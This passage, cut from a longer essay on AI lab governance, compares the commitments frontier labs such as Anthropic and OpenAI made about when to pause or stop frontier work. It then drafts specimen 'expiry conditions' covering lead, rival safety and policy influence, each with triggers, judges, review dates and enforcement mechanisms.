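| Build tools to pace AI research | Speed of automated research | None | Yes |
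| Carlsmith would leave | His freedom to write | Less than he wants | Yes |

The critics' indicators are mostly easier to check. Anyone can see which bills a lab supports or what its chief executive says about extinction, whereas Anthropic's test of a "significant lead" depends on what rivals are doing in secret. But the words "substantial", "broad" and "strong" in the critics' triggers are as open to argument as "significant", and the one clear number, 10%, measures the wrong thing. Critics have often had a stronger case when they used a lab's own words, as with OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing and Anthropic's pause pledge.

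Critics also find it easier to be strict, because they don't have to carry out the consequence and they lose nothing if Anthropic closes. Carlsmith and Coxon put their own jobs at stake, which gives them more reason to think carefully but also more reason to put off the decision.

Critics rarely wrote anything down before the event. One exception was *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an anonymous plea posted while the company was still deciding whether to do so. Some commenters replied that people at Anthropic were probably already weighing such concerns, and one thought somebody should write a more detailed version. The writer came to dislike the post and deleted most of it, so readers can no longer compare its reasons with what happened after the release.

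## A set of expiry conditions drafted from these cases

The table compares six conditions that labs wrote down with the seven parts of a usable condition. "None" means the lab published nothing for that part.

| Condition | Premise | Indicator | Trigger | Judge | Review date | Consequence | Amendment rule | Met, and what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter promise (2018) | A late race leaves no time for safety | A careful rival's closeness to AGI | "Better-than-even chance" within two years, as an example | None | None | Stop competing and assist | None | Disputed; OpenAI kept competing |
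| AGI clause with Microsoft (October 2025 terms) | AGI should not belong to one investor | AGI, under an unpublished definition | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel agrees | Expert panel | 2030, for research rights | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights | Both companies agree | No; the companies dropped it in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's release gap (2022) | Releasing far ahead of others speeds up the race | Claude's lead over public models | A "smaller" gap, with no number | Anthropic | None | Release becomes acceptable | None | Yes, in Anthropic's view; it deployed Claude by March 2023 |
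| Anthropic's pessimistic scenario (2023) | Careful work can make AI safe | Failed safety research | None | None | None | Sound the alarm, and perhaps stop | None | A co-founder saw no evidence of it in 2025; work went on |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023) | Safeguards can keep up with capabilities | Tests for dangerous abilities | A model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic's managers | Every three months, later six | Pause | Board approval, no notice period | Anthropic never declared it met, and dropped it in February 2026 |
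| Anthropic's "significant lead" test (2026) | A leader can afford to wait | Rivals' closeness to a highly capable model | "Clear evidence" that none is close | Not named; by default, Anthropic's managers | Every three to six months, in Risk Reports | Delay while the lead lasts | Board approval, no notice period | Probably not; Anthropic delayed its next model anyway |

All six cases have a premise and something to monitor. Only the Microsoft clause had an outside judge, three have no review date, and none requires notice before a change. The consequences are mostly mild, since only the Charter promise clearly required a lab to give up its own frontier work. In its policy's appendix on competitors, Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether a promise applies, and will have to rely on its own judgment. This is a good reason to choose a judge with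 access to internal information from more than one lab.

### Three specimen conditions

The conditions below are for an imaginary safety-focused lab with five rivals at the frontier. All the numbers and dates are illustrative.

| Part | Lead | Rivals | Policy influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The lab is far enough ahead to spend time on safety and still finish first. | If the lab left, less careful developers would take its place. | Working at the frontier lets the lab win binding rules that would not otherwise exist. |
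| Indicator | Months ahead of the nearest rival, on a public capability index and in evaluators' comparison of the labs' best internal models. | An outside assessor's ratings of every frontier lab on testing, security, outside access and kept promises. | A national law that makes outsiders test frontier models and lets a regulator block any model that fails. |
| Trigger | Less than three months on both measures, at two half-yearly reviews in a row. | Three of the five rivals rate at least as high as the lab. | No such law by the end of 2028. |
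| Judge | A panel of three. The lab picks one member, the evaluators pick another, and those two pick the chair. | The assessor, on a five-year contract that the lab cannot end early. | A retired appeal judge, who rules only on whether a law fits the description. |
| Review date | 30 June and 31 December. | Every 30 September, and within 60 days of a serious incident at any frontier lab. | A progress report at the end of 2027 and a ruling at the end of 2028. |
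| Consequence | Within 60 days the lab publishes a case for its frontier work that does not rely on a lead. It starts no larger training run until the panel accepts the case. | Within a year the lab merges its frontier work with an equally careful lab, or moves to safety work behind the frontier. | The lab re-argues its case in public, counting its influence as zero. If the judge's panel of economists and safety researchers rejects the case, frontier training ends. |
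| Amendment rule | Twelve months' notice, and no changes after a first failed review. | New criteria apply from the next rating, and the assessor publishes results under the old ones too. | The date cannot move. The description of the law can only become stricter. |

The numbers should come from comparing three options. The break-even formula compared a frontier lab only with no lab, but a lab can also work behind the frontier, testing other companies' models and doing safety research on its own older models. Suppose that this keeps half the research benefit (0.1 points) and a third of the influence (0.1 points), and still does 0.1 points of harm through acceleration. Working behind the frontier is then worth +0.1, compared with +0.3 at the frontier. The lab should move behind the frontier once its frontier work is worth less than +0.1, without waiting for that work to do net harm.

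### The lead condition

A lead mainly affects p, the chance that the lab's model is the decisive one. A lab that has lost its lead but is level with five rivals has a p of about one in six, for which the formula gives +0.23. Staying at the frontier is still better than moving behind it, so losing the lead should only require the lab to argue its case again. If p fell below 0.1, the lab would do more good behind the frontier, and the panel should reject any new case that depends on catching up.

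Only one lab can pass this test at a time, so it suits only a lab that uses the lead argument. A lab that has never claimed to be ahead can leave it out.

The easiest way for a lab to game the condition is to stay three months ahead by cutting its safety testing, which would defeat the purpose of having a lead. The panel should subtract any time the lab saved by testing less. If a lab is four months ahead after cutting its testing from three months to one, its lead counts as two months, and the lab fails the review. A lab could also release a strong model just before every second review, because a single pass restarts the count. The panel can prevent this by averaging the lead over each half-year. Finally, the lab could leave an inconvenient competitor off the list of rivals, so the evaluators should draw up the list.

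### The rivals condition

The assessor's ratings are a proxy for the gap between the rivals' risk and the lab's. Suppose that each of the five rivals is equally likely to take the lab's place, that a careless rival carries 10 points of risk, and that a careful one carries 8, the same as the lab. The net value of the lab's frontier work is then +0.14 with two careful rivals, +0.06 with three, and −0.02 with four. Moving behind the frontier becomes the better choice once three rivals are careful. If the two nearest rivals would take all of the lab's business and staff, only their ratings should count.

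This condition gives the lab an incentive to keep its safety methods secret, because rivals that copied them would make the condition more likely to be met. The assessor should therefore credit rivals with any safeguard the lab refused to share with them. The lab might also press for criteria that favor it, such as the number of safety papers it publishes.

Common standards would make the ratings much easier. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, partly so that careful developers do not lose out to others. An assessor could use that same evidence to rate each lab.

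A merger would remove one competitor from the race and keep the lab's safety staff close to a frontier model. But competition authorities might block it, and it would put more power in one company, so the condition also lets the lab move behind the frontier instead. This would work only if other labs let its safety staff study their models, and the lab should negotiate that access in advance.

### The policy condition

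This condition tests the influence term. Its deadline gives the Congress that meets in January 2027 nearly its whole two-year term to act.

The obvious way to game the condition is to support a weak law that fits its wording. Anthropic's October draft would have met a condition requiring "a power to block dangerous models", even though the draft tightly limited that power. Under the specimen, failing a test must be enough to block a model. The framework Amodei proposed in November would probably qualify, since Mathur reports that it includes mandatory testing by agencies or licensed third parties and lets regulators block both releases and internal training.

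A missed deadline should have a harsher consequence than a lost lead. Without influence, the formula gives zero for the lab both at the frontier and behind it, where the lab would have even less influence. The lab must show that something else has improved, for example that its safety research now helps every other developer. If it can't, and either of the other triggers has also been reached, it should close, paying its staff and handing its safety research to an organisation that will continue it.

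### The lead condition in late 2026

At 15 index points a year, a three-month lead is 3.75 points. If Anthropic had adopted the lead condition at the start of 2026, it would probably have failed on the public measure in both June and December, because the typical leader on Epoch's index had kept the top place for only about seven weeks.

The other measure is harder to reconstruct because no outsider has published a comparison of the labs' best internal models. Amodei said that Anthropic led by several months before it held back Mythos, and that it had given up a significant part of that lead by June. It may still have led by more than three months then. By the end of November he described American labs as rarely more than a few months apart. In late October thezvi thought that Anthropic had the best product on the market again after a weak third quarter, and Google reportedly led one index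 soon afterwards. A three-month lead looks unlikely in December.

The result depends on how the panel treats the missing June comparison. If it accepts the company's word, December is the first failure, and the trigger could come no earlier than 30 June 2027. If a missing comparison counts as a failure, the panel would have to act on 31 December 2026. Anthropic would then have until 1 March to publish a new case and could not start a larger run in January as planned.

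The first reading is fairer, because Anthropic did not agree to admit outside evaluators until September. From then on, a missing comparison should count as a failure, or a lab could keep claiming a lead by refusing to let anyone measure it. So given the facts in late 2026, the condition would produce a warning. Anthropic could no longer amend the condition, and would have six months to regain a lead or prepare a case that did not depend on having one.

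### Whether rivals would exploit a public trigger

A rival that knew the lead condition could try to trigger it. If the panel took two months to accept the lab's new case, a larger run might start two months late, and at 15 points a year the rival would gain about 2.5 points. That gain matters, but the rival would have to keep the gap below three months on both measures for at least half a year, and it is already trying to do that for commercial reasons.

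The policy condition is easier for competitors to exploit. A company that opposed regulation could help defeat a bill and also force a careful competitor to defend its existence. The lab can reduce this incentive by making the first consequence of meeting the condition a public argument rather than an automatic exit. Exploiting the rivals condition, however, could do some good, because a company that improved its safety rating to push a competitor out would have become safer.

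A lab could also give the panel the exact number of months in a sealed document and publish the rest of the condition. This would stop rivals from aiming at the threshold, but outsiders would have to trust the panel until it opened the document. Sealing the number seems worthwhile only for the lead condition. Labs can tolerate some disclosure, though. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity although it considers the figures commercially sensitive.

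### Whether investors would fund it

Anthropic has already warned investors that its purpose could cost them money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warned in its filing that it might delay or abandon opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes another warning that the company's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic still raised $81 billion in what the Associated Press calls the largest initial public offering on record.

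Those were general warnings, which investors can easily ignore. According to thezvi, Anthropic also told them that its business would lose to rivals unless its AI learned to improve itself. Investors might not have funded that plan if it had included a condition that could end it.

Investors can estimate how much a specific condition would reduce what they should pay for a lab's shares. If they thought there was a 15% chance that a trigger would end the lab's frontier work within five years, and that this would reduce the company's value by 40%, they should pay about 6% less. An $81 billion offering would then raise about $76 billion. A lab could probably accept that, though investors might react more negatively than this estimate implies. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a Wharton professor, who said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund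 a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Investors would at least know more about that risk if the company said what would make it stop.

Long contracts for computing power are a bigger obstacle. According to figures thezvi reproduces, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $252 billion "regardless of actual usage". At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the offering brought that to roughly $213 billion before any later spending. If it stopped training frontier models, it could keep selling access to its existing ones, but their value would fall as rivals improved. A lab that takes its own expiry condition seriously should negotiate the right to transfer its computing contracts to someone else. It would have to do so before signing, while the suppliers still want its business.

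### What to do about events that nobody listed

None of the three conditions measures acceleration. If the lab invented a training method that every rival copied within weeks, its acceleration cost might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 points. That would eliminate its net benefit without triggering any of the conditions. The judges should therefore estimate the whole formula once a year, even if they can only give a range.

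Employees could also have the right to demand a review, because they often see a problem first. A petition signed by 5% of staff might be enough. By one estimate, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the July letter on pacing, so employees could meet that threshold on a serious issue.

Unforeseen events can also make it unwise to act on a trigger. In a war, for example, a government might ask a lab not to stop. The lab could then ask the judge to suspend the consequence for 90 days, with a published reason and no automatic renewal. By contrast, under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could decide for itself that a rival's conduct justified lowering its safeguards.

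Anthropic already plans for remote events. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes provisions in Anthropic's filing for when most of the founders have left, including a board that divides into three groups with staggered terms. The stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". These provisions settle who will run the company, and Anthropic could make a similar effort to settle what would end its frontier work.

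### Making a condition hard to drop

A commitment is credible when the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or when someone else can enforce it. A statement of principles rarely meets either condition. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter before he left. Yet Anthropic, which he went on to found, has no equivalent of the Charter's promise to stop competing. Anthropic's scaling policy was easy to revise, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

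A board is stronger, but its members need to be able to keep their seats despite the reaction, and few boards will impose a consequence that immediately makes every employee poorer. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, so they were free to dismiss Altman in 2023. TIME reports that he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares, and that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned.

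Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more limited role. In 2023, a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit reports that the trust can now elect and remove a majority of directors, while a single share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A lab that wanted its trust to enforce an expiry condition could put the condition in its certificate of incorporation and require the trust's consent to any change. The founders would also have to give up their power to overrule the trust, at least on this subject.

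Contracts with outsiders are more precise, but the parties can agree to cancel them. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original AGI clause as vague and says OpenAI alone could invoke it. Microsoft and OpenAI added an expert panel in October 2025 and abandoned the arrangement six months later, in an agreement that OpenAI (2026) said would provide "long-term clarity". The other party to an expiry condition should have no commercial reason to release the lab from it, so a charity that funds safety research would be a better choice than an investor or supplier.

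The lab could also deposit money that would go to the charity if the judge found the lab had ignored a trigger. A deposit of $10 billion would have tied up about 8% of what Anthropic held at the end of June. That is probably too little to stop a company determined to stay at the frontier, where the potential profits are much larger. But it would pay for a lot of safety research, and losing it would be embarrassing.

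A public authority is harder to persuade than a business partner. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, saying that in OpenAI's restructuring his office "secured concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". In the same negotiation, he could have asked for someone to judge the Charter promise and a date to review it. The next lab that needs a state's approval could offer both terms, and the state could then go to court if the lab skipped a review.

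Anthropic already has a way to check whether it carries out such reviews. Its policy requires outside reviewers to check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, and staff can report violations anonymously. The outside reviewers do not judge whether the results were good, but they could easily confirm that a panel met on 30 June and published its findings.

Employees are the most likely to resist when a trigger is reached, so they should know about the trigger before they join. A lab could put the condition in every job offer and promise that staff will keep their vested shares and receive a year's pay if frontier work ends. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this to offer their staff in 2023.
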